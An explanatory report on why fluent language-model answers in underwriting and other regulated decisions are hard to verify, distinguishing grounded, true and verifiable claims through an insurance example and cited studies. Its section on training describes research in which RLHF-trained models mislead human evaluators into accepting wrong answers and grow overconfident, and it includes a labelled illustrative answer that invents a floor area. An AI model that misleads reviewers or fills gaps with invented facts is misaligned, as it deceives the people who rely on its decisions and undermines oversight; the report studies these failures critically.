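# Why Fluent but Ungrounded AI Answers Are Hard to Verify, and What That Means for Insurance and Other Regulated Decisions

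## How a language model answers with and without documents

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and researchers have begun testing them on decisions that regulated firms make about people and businesses. One such decision is underwriting, in which an insurer decides whether to cover an applicant. A system built on a language model can answer from training alone, or it can first receive relevant documents, such as the application, the insurer's rules or a property record. The model computes its answer the same way in both cases, and the documents change only its input.

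### Predicting the next token

*Language Models*, a guide for lay readers (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), explains that at each step the model estimates how likely every word in its vocabulary is to come next. Each estimate is a number between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. The surrounding software picks either the most probable word or one drawn at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In practice the "words" are tokens, which include whole common words and pieces of rarer ones.

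For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the question and on everything already written. Once the answer contains a name or a number, the rest of the answer depends on it much as it depends on the question. Serrano and colleagues also note that models in practice give every word a probability above zero, so a model can always produce a next word.

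The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which in current models are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the model predicts the next token of text gathered mostly from the web, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Grammar alone can improve predictions up to a point, but further improvement requires facts. If a sentence breaks off just before the year of the Declaration of Independence, "1501" is as fluent as "1776", and a model will favor 1776 only if its parameters reflect some history.

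*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "parametric memory" for what a model stores in its parameters and can reproduce from training. This memory includes no record of where anything came from. According to Serrano and colleagues (2023), models encode patterns in their training text and do not look the text up. They knew of no practical way to trace a model's output back to the documents that shaped it. They give the example of two US lawyers who used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing that year. The filing was fluent, but the precedents it cited, complete with judges and parties, did not exist, and the judge fined both lawyers.

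### From completing text to answering questions

A model that has had only this first round of training continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar, like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

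Developers call the further training post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction tuning continues next-token training on example questions paired with good answers. Preference tuning works on whole answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula converts a difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j:

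P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance. Developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They train on ratings from other models as well as from people.

The remaining method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) contrasts it with preference tuning, which trains against a learned judge of taste. Here a program judges the answer, for instance by running a unit test or comparing a result with the known one. That works well for arithmetic and code. A program can rarely check a paragraph of reasons about one particular shop, so ratings probably have the most influence on such paragraphs. The standard reward model reads only the prompt and the answer. If the prompt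 lacked the document that would settle a claim, the score cannot take that document into account.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these reasoning systems and illustrates the gain with a riddle about something dark in the morning that someone first grinds and then drowns. A reasoning system writes out and rejects "pencil" and "candle" before it answers "coffee bean". A system without the intermediate steps answers "sugar cube" and also gives a clue-by-clue explanation, which includes the claim that white sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. The steps help with problems of this sort, but they are still tokens, and the model generates them in the same way as the rest of its output.

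### Adding documents

A model receives everything for one answer as a single sequence of tokens. In the usual layout, as Lambert describes it, a system message with the operator's instructions comes first, followed by the user's message, with special markers separating them. A final marker opens the assistant's turn and cues the model to write. An insurer might put its instructions in the system message and the application in the user's message. A clause from the underwriting rules or the result of a database lookup would be more text in the same sequence. In the formula for p(y | x), this added text becomes part of x, and the rest of the formula does not change.

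Something has to fetch that material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system around it: ChatGPT is a system, in which several models work together with a chat interface, web access and other software. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a common way for a system to choose which text to add. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, a study from Brigham Young University, break it into four steps:

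1. The system encodes the question as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning.
2. It searches a store of passages, each with a vector of its own, for the ones closest to the question.
3. It inserts those passages into the model's input.
4. The model generates an answer from the enlarged input.

Lewis and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2020, used Wikipedia as the store. They split it into 21 million passages of about 100 words and trained the search and the text generator together. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a simpler form, which runs an off-the-shelf search and adds the results to the question. Richardson and colleagues took much the same approach with a 143-page underwriting guidebook. They split it into 1,000-character chunks that overlapped by 200 characters, so that fewer rules would lose their beginning or end. In the plain RAG version,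 they built a single search query from the applicant's type of business and the description of its operations.

A search of this kind ranks passages by closeness and returns the top few, whether or not any of them answers the question. The model can still draw on its parametric memory when it has these passages. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8 percent of test questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. They count this as an advantage over systems that can only copy retrieved text, which would have scored zero. It is an advantage on a quiz, but the other 88 percent of the system's answers to these questions did not match the reference.

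The two sources can also mix within a phrase. When Lewis and colleagues' system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it gave one retrieved passage a lot of weight for the first word of a book title. After that word, the weight spread across the passages, which suggests that the generator was finishing the title by itself. When given only the words "The Sun" and no passages, the generator completed the title as *The Sun Also Rises*. A reader can't tell from the finished sentence where the retrieved text stopped influencing it.

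### Maple Street Market

Richardson and colleagues tested their systems on the Business Owner Policy, which insures small businesses. The guidebook and applications are synthetic because insurers can rarely share real ones. Each application should end in one of three decisions: accept, reject, or refer to a human underwriter. The researchers instructed every model to give a rationale with its decision and list any missing or decisive facts, so each decision should come with reasons even when there is little evidence for it.

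In one of their worked examples, slightly simplified, a grocery is eligible under the guidebook only if its grocery area is below 5,000 square feet. A shop named Maple Street Market applies for cover. Its application describes a neighborhood grocery and cafe in a mixed-use building but doesn't give the floor area, and no outside record does either.

Whether the insurer should accept the shop depends on the missing number. Richardson and colleagues also give versions of the same shop in which the grocery area can be calculated. If groceries take up half of 12,000 square feet, the area is 6,000 and the insurer should reject the application. If they take up a third of 8,000, the area is about 2,667 and the shop meets the limit. When the number is missing, a better search of the guidebook would not help, because the guidebook contains the insurer's rules and would not be expected to list the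 measurements of an applicant's shop.

Here are two possible answers. Both are written for illustration, and neither is the output of a real system.

> This application should be referred to an underwriter. The guidebook accepts a grocery only if its grocery area is below 5,000 square feet, and the application does not state the grocery area.

> The decision is to accept Maple Street Market, a neighborhood grocery and cafe. Under the guidebook, a grocery qualifies only if its grocery area is below 5,000 square feet, and Maple Street Market's is about 3,200.

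The acceptance reads as well as the referral. A busy underwriter might prefer it because it gives a decision and a figure to support it. The rule it cites is correct, and 3,200 is less than 5,000. But the 3,200 has no source. Neither the application nor the guidebook gives this shop's area, and there is no reason to think that any model's training text included it. The figure is a likely size for a neighborhood grocery, and next-token prediction produces likely continuations. Once the figure is in the text, "within the limit" follows naturally.

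Accepting the shop would be the correct decision if it really measures 3,200 square feet, but the underwriter could not learn from the answer whether it does. To find the flaw, someone has to go back to the application and notice that the figure is absent, which is harder than noticing a wrong figure. On applications like this one, where the decisive fact was missing everywhere, the plain RAG system in the study made the right decision only 53.5 percent of the time, even with the stronger of the two models tested.

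When a system gives a decision and its reasons, how can the person who must rely on it tell whether the reasons rest on evidence or the model has filled a gap with something likely? And what must an insurer, lender or other regulated firm be able to show about the answer before acting on it?

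## Grounded, true and verifiable are three different properties

The figure of 3,200 square feet in the made-up acceptance of Maple Street Market is grounded if the file supports it, true if it is right, and verifiable if the underwriter can check it. Knowing whether the figure has one of these properties doesn't settle whether it has the others.

### Grounding

A claim is a statement in an answer that someone can check on its own. The evidence set for an answer is the documents, data and tool results that the system received or fetched to produce it. A claim is grounded if the evidence set supports it, and an answer is grounded if all its claims are.

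Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, writes this in the notation of sets. K(r) is the content of a response r, meaning all the claims it makes. E is the evidence, which someone outside the model must authorize without first looking up the right answer. E_C∗ is the closure of E, or everything that follows from the evidence by permitted reasoning. To build the closure, start with the evidence, add whatever one round of reasoning yields, reason again from the larger set, and continue. The C stands for a limit on computation. A response is grounded in E when

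K(r) ⊆ E_C∗

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also in the set on the right, so a single claim outside the closure makes the whole response ungrounded. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) gives a grounded and an ungrounded answer about when a party's duty to preserve documents ends. Both mention the end of the litigation. The grounded answer adds the point at which the party no longer reasonably anticipates litigation. The ungrounded one instead adds the filing of a motion to dismiss, which the source material does not support. The rest of the two answers is identical and grounded.

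Some researchers relax the rule. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports grounding both for all the claims in an answer and for only the core claims, which make up the final answer without the explanation. The core-only count may suit a quiz, but in the Maple Street acceptance it could leave out the 3,200, because that figure is part of the explanation even though the decision depends on it.

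Anyone who has the claims and the closure can apply Karpowicz's test without knowing the right answer. He also proves that a mechanical procedure can apply it if the response makes a finite number of claims and there is a way to decide whether any given claim belongs to the closure. A simple database lookup can decide this, but for a guidebook in ordinary English, a person or another model has to judge what follows from the text.

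The closure also assumes that new evidence never cancels an old conclusion, but insurance rules can violate that assumption. Suppose a guidebook accepts small groceries on one page and, forty pages later, excludes any grocery with a deep fryer. The first page alone seems to support accepting a small grocery with a deep fryer, but the exclusion reverses that conclusion. Karpowicz acknowledges that this kind of reasoning needs a more complex definition. In practice, an underwriter should test a claim against the whole evidence set, including the passages that count against it.

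*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives an older definition. A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies passages P with it and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The hearer has to understand s first. Nobody can test "He was 25 years old" until someone expands it into a full claim, such as that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The date of the statement can also matter, as it does for "George Harrison died over 15 years ago".

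Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other tests, so an attributable statement, like a grounded one, can be false. Their definition also requires the system to point to the supporting passages. An answer can be grounded in a 143-page guidebook without any indication of which page supports it.

### Truth

Karpowicz gives two examples of answers that are grounded or true, but not both. In the first, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the retrieved documents cover the country's population and largest cities but not its government. The model answers "Canberra", which is true but ungrounded because the fact came from parametric memory. In the second, a document wrongly gives the boiling point of water as 100°C at every altitude. A model that repeats this figure for the summit of Everest gives a grounded but false answer, since water boils there at about 70°C.

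Often nobody can establish whether a claim is true, so a checker needs the label "unresolved" as well as "true" and "false". An unresolved claim is still either true or false, but the checker could not find out which. Each of the three labels can apply to a grounded or an ungrounded claim, which gives six cases, and Maple Street Market can serve as an example of each.

| | True | False | Unresolved |
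|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded: the application gives a floor area of 8,000 square feet, one third of it groceries, and the answer gives a grocery area of about 2,667 | A surveyor measures about 2,667 | The owner understated the share, and a surveyor measures 6,000 | Nobody measures the shop, and no other record gives its area |
| Ungrounded: the application gives no area, and the answer gives about 3,200 | A surveyor measures about 3,200 | A surveyor measures 6,000 | Nobody measures the shop, and no other record gives its area |

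An underwriter who has only the answer and the file can tell the rows apart by comparing the two, but cannot tell apart the three cases within a row, because they differ only in what a surveyor would find. An insurer can therefore test grounding when it makes the decision, but may have to wait to learn whether the answer is true. Grounding also matters when the answer is false. If the owner understated the share of groceries, the insurer can produce the application and ask the owner about it, but if the model made up the figure of 3,200, there is no document to produce.

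Evidence can also contradict a claim. If the application gave 6,000 square feet and the answer gave 3,200, the answer would be ungrounded by the definition above, but an attentive reader could catch the conflict. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls such claims "refuted" and reserves "ungrounded" for claims that the retrieved passages do not support but that may still be true. This distinction helps a reader decide whether to correct a claim or look for more evidence.

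### Hard cases

Common knowledge is the most frequent complication. If the acceptance added that a cafe serves drinks, nothing in the file would support the claim, but no underwriter would object. The generic hearer in Rashkin and colleagues' test has some background knowledge, such as that musicians release albums. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over research literature, uses a stricter rule, under which a true claim counts as unsupported if the cited page does not contain it. Karpowicz's definition allows either approach, because the authorized evidence may include part of the model's own knowledge if an operator explicitly approves it. An insurer could sensibly approve general facts in advance, such as arithmetic and the meaning of "cafe", but not facts about the applicant, such as the floor area of their shop.

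A figure can also be grounded without appearing in any document. Suppose a property record lists 8,000 square feet and the application gives the grocery section as one third of the floor area. Together they support a grocery area of about 2,667 square feet, though neither contains that figure. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) gives annotators a separate mark for claims that two documents support only jointly, and the annotation rules in *RankJudge* (2026) accept reasonable synthesis across several statements.

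Such calculations are risky because they depend on assumptions that connect the inputs. Rashkin and colleagues add running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes to get 558 minutes for *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum holds only if the reader knows which films make up the trilogy and all three times refer to the theatrical editions. Likewise, if the property record includes a basement and the owner's "one third" does not, the evidence does not support 2,667, even though the multiplication is right.

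Some citations are real but do not support the claim. In *PageRecall*, the cited text supported only 39 of 67 answer components in the development set, according to an auditor that was the same model as the rest of the system. When the researchers made the system withdraw unsupported answers, its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.2 to 53.7 percent, so many of the withdrawn answers had been correct. Retrieval gives the reader documents to check, but those documents may not support the claim. Richardson and colleagues therefore seem to overstate when they write that retrieval ensures that a firm can trace each response to specific supporting documents. The Maple Street acceptance has this fault, since it cites a genuine rule next to a measurement that the rule cannot support.

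*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found claims supported by pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited. These claims are grounded, but a reader who follows the citations won't find the support. At least 15 to 20 percent of all claims had no support in either the cited or the uncited pages, and these received the lowest factuality scores.

A checker who sees only part of the evidence can also get the verdict wrong. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), an automated scorer first judged claims against shortened passages. When the same model scored the same claims against the full passages, with the same instructions, 57 of 132 verdicts for the retrieval system changed.

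A guess is ungrounded even when it is correct. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B small tables with one value missing, a tool that could supply it, and an instruction not to assume it. Each table had two hidden versions that looked identical to the model, and a given answer was right in one and wrong in the other. In 64 cases where the missing value mattered, the model gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 11 were right and 10 were wrong. Supplying the value corrected all 10 errors and left the 11 correct answers unchanged.

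Bronder detects such answers without an answer key. His program puts each permitted value into the blank and works out the correct answer. If the answer changes from one value to another, the visible evidence cannot support a definite answer. By the same test, a decision to accept or reject Maple Street Market is ungrounded while its grocery area is missing. The study is small and its tasks are artificial. A second model, Gemma 4, used the tool every time and never made an unsupported claim.

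Better accuracy doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) studied models that read images as well as text, and found that nearly three in ten correct answers came before the model had received the evidence for them. Gemini-3.7-Flash was correct 83.0 percent of the time but both correct and grounded only 58.8 percent of the time, the largest absolute gap in the study. A model that is right more often has more correct answers that could be ungrounded, even if such answers make up a smaller share of the total.

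Claims of absence are hard to check for a different reason, which is that no passage can be quoted to support them. In the Maple Street example, the good answer is a referral, and it depends on the claim that the application does not give the grocery area. The checking rules in *RankJudge* exclude most negative claims on the grounds that absence cannot be verified at the level of a single claim. With a short application, though, an underwriter can read the whole document and confirm that the figure is missing. An insurer that adopted the *RankJudge* rule unchanged would not score the most important statement in a good referral.

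### What counts as a hallucination

In the strict sense, a hallucination is a claim stated as fact that is both ungrounded and false. Only one of the six Maple Street cases qualifies, the one in which the model makes up 3,200 and the surveyor finds 6,000. A count of such hallucinations leaves out correct guesses, errors copied from a bad source, and claims that nobody could confirm or refute.

Other writers use "hallucination" more broadly. Karpowicz adopts a common definition covering output that is incorrect, inconsistent or unsupported by training data. In his theorems, however, the word refers to a model's excess confidence, and he calls a correct answer given with such confidence a "lucky hallucination". Under this second usage, a high count of hallucinations could include many true statements, and readers could not tell how many from the count alone.

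Richardson and colleagues describe hallucination as asserting facts "not grounded in the external world". That wording does not separate support from truth. If an unsupported figure of 3,200 square feet for Maple Street Market happens to be correct, it is unclear whether the definition would count it as a hallucination. Trautmann and colleagues include factual accuracy, legal interpretation and attribution in their definition of grounding. Lawyers care about all of these, but they cannot tell from a single verdict of "ungrounded" whether the system invented a rule, misread one, or credited it to the wrong source.

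### Measuring grounding and truth separately

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark from NashNova Research, shows why it matters to keep the two apart. It consists of 230 financial requests from real use, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English. They range from a question about whether the Nasdaq 100 and QQQ are two different funds to a request for a full valuation of a food company. Many have several defensible answers, so the benchmark has no answer key.

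The researchers put every request to 18 configurations. A configuration combines a model, a setting for how much it reasons, and a harness, which is the program that drives the model. The harness determines which tools the model has, whether it searches, and what enters its input. It also leaves a trace, a record of the tool calls and their results, which serves as the evidence set. One model then split each of the 4,140 answers into factual claims, leaving out forecasts, opinions and recommendations. An auditing system built on another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, examined each claim in two stages:

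1. Provenance. The auditor looks for support in the trace for every substantive part of the claim. Retrieved text and tool results count, as do calculations whose inputs appear in the trace. The model's own reasoning does not.
2. Verification. The auditor decides whether the claim is true, using reliable material from the trace and, where that is insufficient or conflicting, outside sources. It marks a claim as refuted only if evidence explicitly conflicts with it. A claim without enough evidence either way is unverified.

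The published cases illustrate the labels. The model Kimi K3 wrote that shares in the toy company Pop Mart were up 16.6 percent for the year, although a report it had retrieved gave a fall of 18 percent. The auditor classed this as a hallucination. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, correctly explained that the cost of capital includes both lenders' interest and the return that equity investors demand. That claim was verified but ungrounded, because nothing the model had retrieved contained the definition. Kimi K3's range of 5 to 5.5 percent for property yields remained unverified. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave average inflation for 1915 to 1970 as roughly 3 percent, a figure it had found in somebody's reading notes on *The Intelligent Investor*. The book gives about 2.5 percent. The claim was false but grounded, because the error was in the notes.

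To test the auditor, the researchers had two of three senior financial experts independently label each sampled claim without knowing which model had written it, and the third resolved disagreements. The auditor matched the experts' final provenance labels on 92.33 percent of 2,126 claims, while the experts matched each other on 93.13 percent. When judging whether 1,372 ungrounded claims were true, the auditor matched the experts on 91.62 percent and the experts matched each other on 90.31 percent. The auditor's Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 for provenance and 0.82 for truth. The auditor is about as consistent with the experts as they are with one another. Its error rate of about 8 percent is still large compared with some of the results below, though the researchers rechecked every refuted claim before counting it.

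All 18 configurations hallucinated at least occasionally. The share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim ran from 0.9 to 47.0 percent. Two configurations make the sharpest contrast:

| | GPT-6 Astra on the Codex CLI harness | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Pi harness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucinated claim | 0.9% | 41.7% |
| Claims hallucinated | 0.03% | 0.62% |
| Claims true but ungrounded | 14.78% | 1.48% |
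| Claims unverified | 1.36% | 1.37% |
| Claims grounded | 83.83% | 96.54% |
| Average claims per answer | 32.1 | 126.8 |

A buyer would choose Astra based on hallucinations alone, but DeepSeek on Pi based on grounding alone. Length explains part of the difference in the first row, since DeepSeek's answers contained about four times as many claims and so had more chances to include a false one. But its hallucination rate per claim was still roughly twenty times Astra's.

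An ungrounded claim is also more likely to be false from some systems than from others. Among the ungrounded claims that the auditor could judge true or false, 0.2 percent of Astra's were false, against 29.5 percent of DeepSeek's on Pi. These requests often concern public companies and standard financial concepts, so Astra's low error rate would be a poor guide to its accuracy on obscure facts, such as the floor area of a neighborhood grocery.

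If every ungrounded claim had been treated as a hallucination, between 42.72 and 91.45 percent of the flagged claims would have been false alarms, depending on the configuration. In the table, DeepSeek on Pi has the lowest share and Astra the highest. These flags would have been false alarms about whether the claims were true, but an insurer that has to show what it based a decision on would still have reason to keep every flag, because each marks a claim with no support in the record.

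Claims that are grounded but false appear to be rare. Across the 18 configurations, the auditor refuted 231 grounded claims out of about 233,000 claims of all kinds. But the auditor could reuse material from the trace when judging truth, so it may have missed errors in the sources themselves.

The audit also changed the ranking. The researchers first scored each answer against a checklist written for the question, which an answer can evidently satisfy with wrong facts. DeepSeek on Pi came first on the checklist alone, but penalties for factual errors took 7.58 points off its score and moved it to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. When the two scoring methods ranked a pair of answers in opposite orders, experts agreed with the audited score 66.1 percent of the time and with the checklist alone 19.9 percent of the time.

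The harness had more influence on grounding than the model did. In a test of three models on the same three harnesses, differences between harnesses accounted for 28.60 percent of the variation in the share of true but ungrounded claims, and differences between models accounted for 8.78 percent. For Claude Opus 5.5, that share was 12.18 percent on Pi, 17.28 percent on Codex CLI and 46.91 percent on DSH. Instructions, tools and settings all varied with the harness, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. But an insurer can't infer how well a system grounds its answers from the name of its model.

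Record-keeping also affects the measurement. Seed-2.1-pro on the Trae Work harness had a grounded share of 0.96 percent, but the researchers had only partial records of its tool use. In another case with partial records, they caution that the missing entries are not evidence that the system used no tools. A claim may have had support that nobody saved, but a later auditor has to treat it as unsupported.

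After adjustment for the configuration and the type of request, the grounded share was 26.3 percentage points higher in answers with recorded access to financial data. Among answers that had retrieved some evidence, the difference was 8.3 points. The researchers do not claim that the data caused the improvement. Differences between requests could also explain it, since some requests both prompt a search for data and lend themselves to grounded answers, while others invite an answer from memory. True but ungrounded claims averaged 36.1 percent on the simplest requests and 13.3 percent on the most complex, while hallucinations rose from 12.2 to 19.6 percent of answers.

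### Verifiable by whom

A claim is verifiable if the person who must rely on it can check it with the sources and time they have. Whether a claim is grounded depends on the evidence, and whether it is true depends on the world. Verifiability also depends on the reader, so the same claim can be verifiable for one person and not for another.

An ungrounded claim may be easy to verify. Anyone with an atlas can confirm that Canberra is Australia's capital, even if the model's documents don't mention it. Readers may also be unable to verify a grounded claim because they cannot see the evidence. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) describes a test system for a fictional insurer, with underwriting guidelines and custom rules that a real company would consider proprietary. If Maple Street Market's insurer keeps its guidebook private, the underwriter can look up the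 5,000-square-foot limit but the shop's owner cannot. The claim is equally grounded for both, because the evidence set is the same.

The owner can check facts about the shop directly, for example by measuring its floor area, but an underwriter who has only the file cannot. Someone who reviews the decision a year later may not have access to the shop or the original evidence, unless the insurer kept the application and the edition of the guidebook that the system used.

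Verifying a claim takes time as well as access to evidence. The auditor in *AgenticFinBench* had the saved trace and a web search, and for Kimi K3, whose answers averaged about 73 claims, it had a budget of 1,800 seconds per question. Few people who rely on an answer will spend half an hour checking it, and a claim they could check only in principle is not verifiable for them.

The underwriter would have to ask the owner whether 3,200, the floor area used in the Maple Street acceptance, is right. The owner could check the figure in an afternoon but, having just been accepted, has little reason to ask which figure the insurer used.

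## Why supported and unsupported answers read alike

An underwriter who has no time to open the file can judge the Maple Street acceptance only by how it reads. The following argument implies that this is a poor way to find out whether the file supports it:

1. A model can learn the form of a justified answer, including its technical terms, structure, precise figures and citations, without having the facts of the case.
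2. Training rewards that form whether or not the evidence is available.
3. Readers judge support partly by form.

Therefore, reading alone separates supported from unsupported answers poorly.

Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact. Let F be a feature of form, such as a precise figure, and let S and U stand for a supported and an unsupported answer:

P(S | F) / P(U | F) = [P(F | S) / P(F | U)] × [P(S) / P(U)]

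The last ratio is the odds that an answer is supported, before anyone reads it. The ratio in the first bracket is the factor by which noticing F should change those odds. If the first two premises hold, unsupported answers have F almost as often as supported ones, so the factor is close to 1 and F should hardly affect the reader's confidence. If the third premise also holds, F affects it anyway. The result is a trust gap, in which readers are more confident in an answer than their evidence justifies.

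### Form without the facts

Underwriting decisions tend to follow a pattern, in which a rule and a fact about the applicant lead to a conclusion. This pattern recurs across many documents, while the floor area of one shop appears in very few, if any. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that training on likely text favors completing patterns over drawing inferences. A model has to memorize facts that follow no pattern one at a time. For m unrelated yes-or-no facts, they put the number of training examples needed at

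n = Ω((m / ε²) × log(m / δ))

Here ε is the allowed error rate, δ is the allowed chance of missing that target, and Ω means that n grows at least this fast. Doubling the number of facts more than doubles the number of examples needed. By contrast, a model that has learned the usual form of an acceptance letter can write one for any shop.

An early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, shows that an answer's fluency depends little on whether its sources support it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four products that answer with citations. Human annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness on a five-point scale before examining its citations.

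| | Fluency | Perceived usefulness | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat's answers were the most fluent and seemed the most useful, but their citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported here, even if the system had retrieved a page that supports it. Across the four products, perceived usefulness and citation accuracy had a correlation of −0.96. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, and these date from early 2023. Liu and colleagues suggest that systems that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but often failed to address the question, while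 systems that departed from their sources were freer to write answers that seemed relevant.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) compares the text of made-up and grounded answers directly. It turns answers into vectors, much as a retrieval system does, and measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Fabricated answers from language models scored between 0.86 and 0.96 against their grounded counterparts, while fabrications by people scored between 0.72 and 0.92. In HaluEval, an established benchmark of model-generated hallucinations, the range was only 0.10 to 0.78, so some fabrications differ noticeably from the real answer. Similar vectors also don't prove that people would confuse two texts. But the high scores fit the Maple Street case, where an invented answer and a grounded one could differ by a single number.

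### What training rewards

Whether preference tuning rewards the form of a justified answer depends partly on what the people who compare the answers like.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people comparing two anonymous models' web-search answers to their own questions. For about 800 conversations, a language model sorted the citations by whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The study then fitted the same kind of formula that reward models use. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. One more unit of either on the study's normalized scale, with everything else equal, gives an answer about a 57 percent chance of winning the vote. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

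Voters also preferred longer answers, with a coefficient of 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions. These results are correlations, so voters may have had other reasons for their choices. Still, a reward model that accurately predicted such votes would probably reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model is trained to win human approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference tuning with a reward model. The researchers gave a small model, Llama-2-7B, questions about long stories, each with two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, then had three minutes to decide which answer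 was right, with access to the story.

After the model was trained with a reward model based on votes from a public chatbot site, the evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that they accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. With a reward model built for the task, that share rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. In a parallel test, ten students judged computer programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it, but their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent.

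The training in this experiment had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The software also cut the stories so short that, for some 86 to 88 percent of questions, the model being trained could not have worked out the answer either. The original study's first author told them that the human judges in earlier work had also not seen the whole story, but they reply that those judges had other aids.

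When they gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They then shortened the story again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary preference tuning teaches models to mislead, but it also shows when the second premise is most likely to hold. Training can reward being right, and so improve the model, if the model and its judge have the evidence, but it can reward only the argument if neither does. An application that omits the floor area resembles the second case. The evaluators' mistakes are still evidence about readers, because the evaluators had the story in front of them and still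 accepted most of the wrong answers that the trained models defended.

Preference tuning may also affect how sure an answer sounds. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate example answers tend to be about as confident as they are accurate, while training for reward makes them overconfident.

### How readers judge

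In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can judge if an answer is correct by reading it. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded.

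The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which participants never saw. They measured both with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The participants' estimates scored between 0.589 and 0.602 depending on the model, and the models' probabilities scored between 0.746 and 0.781. The probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

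A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right from wrong. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A". Participants were also much more confident in answers that were stated with more certainty.

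The models had no documents to draw on, so this experiment measures how well readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones, not how well they tell supported answers from unsupported ones. Experiments on citations come closer to measuring the second ability.

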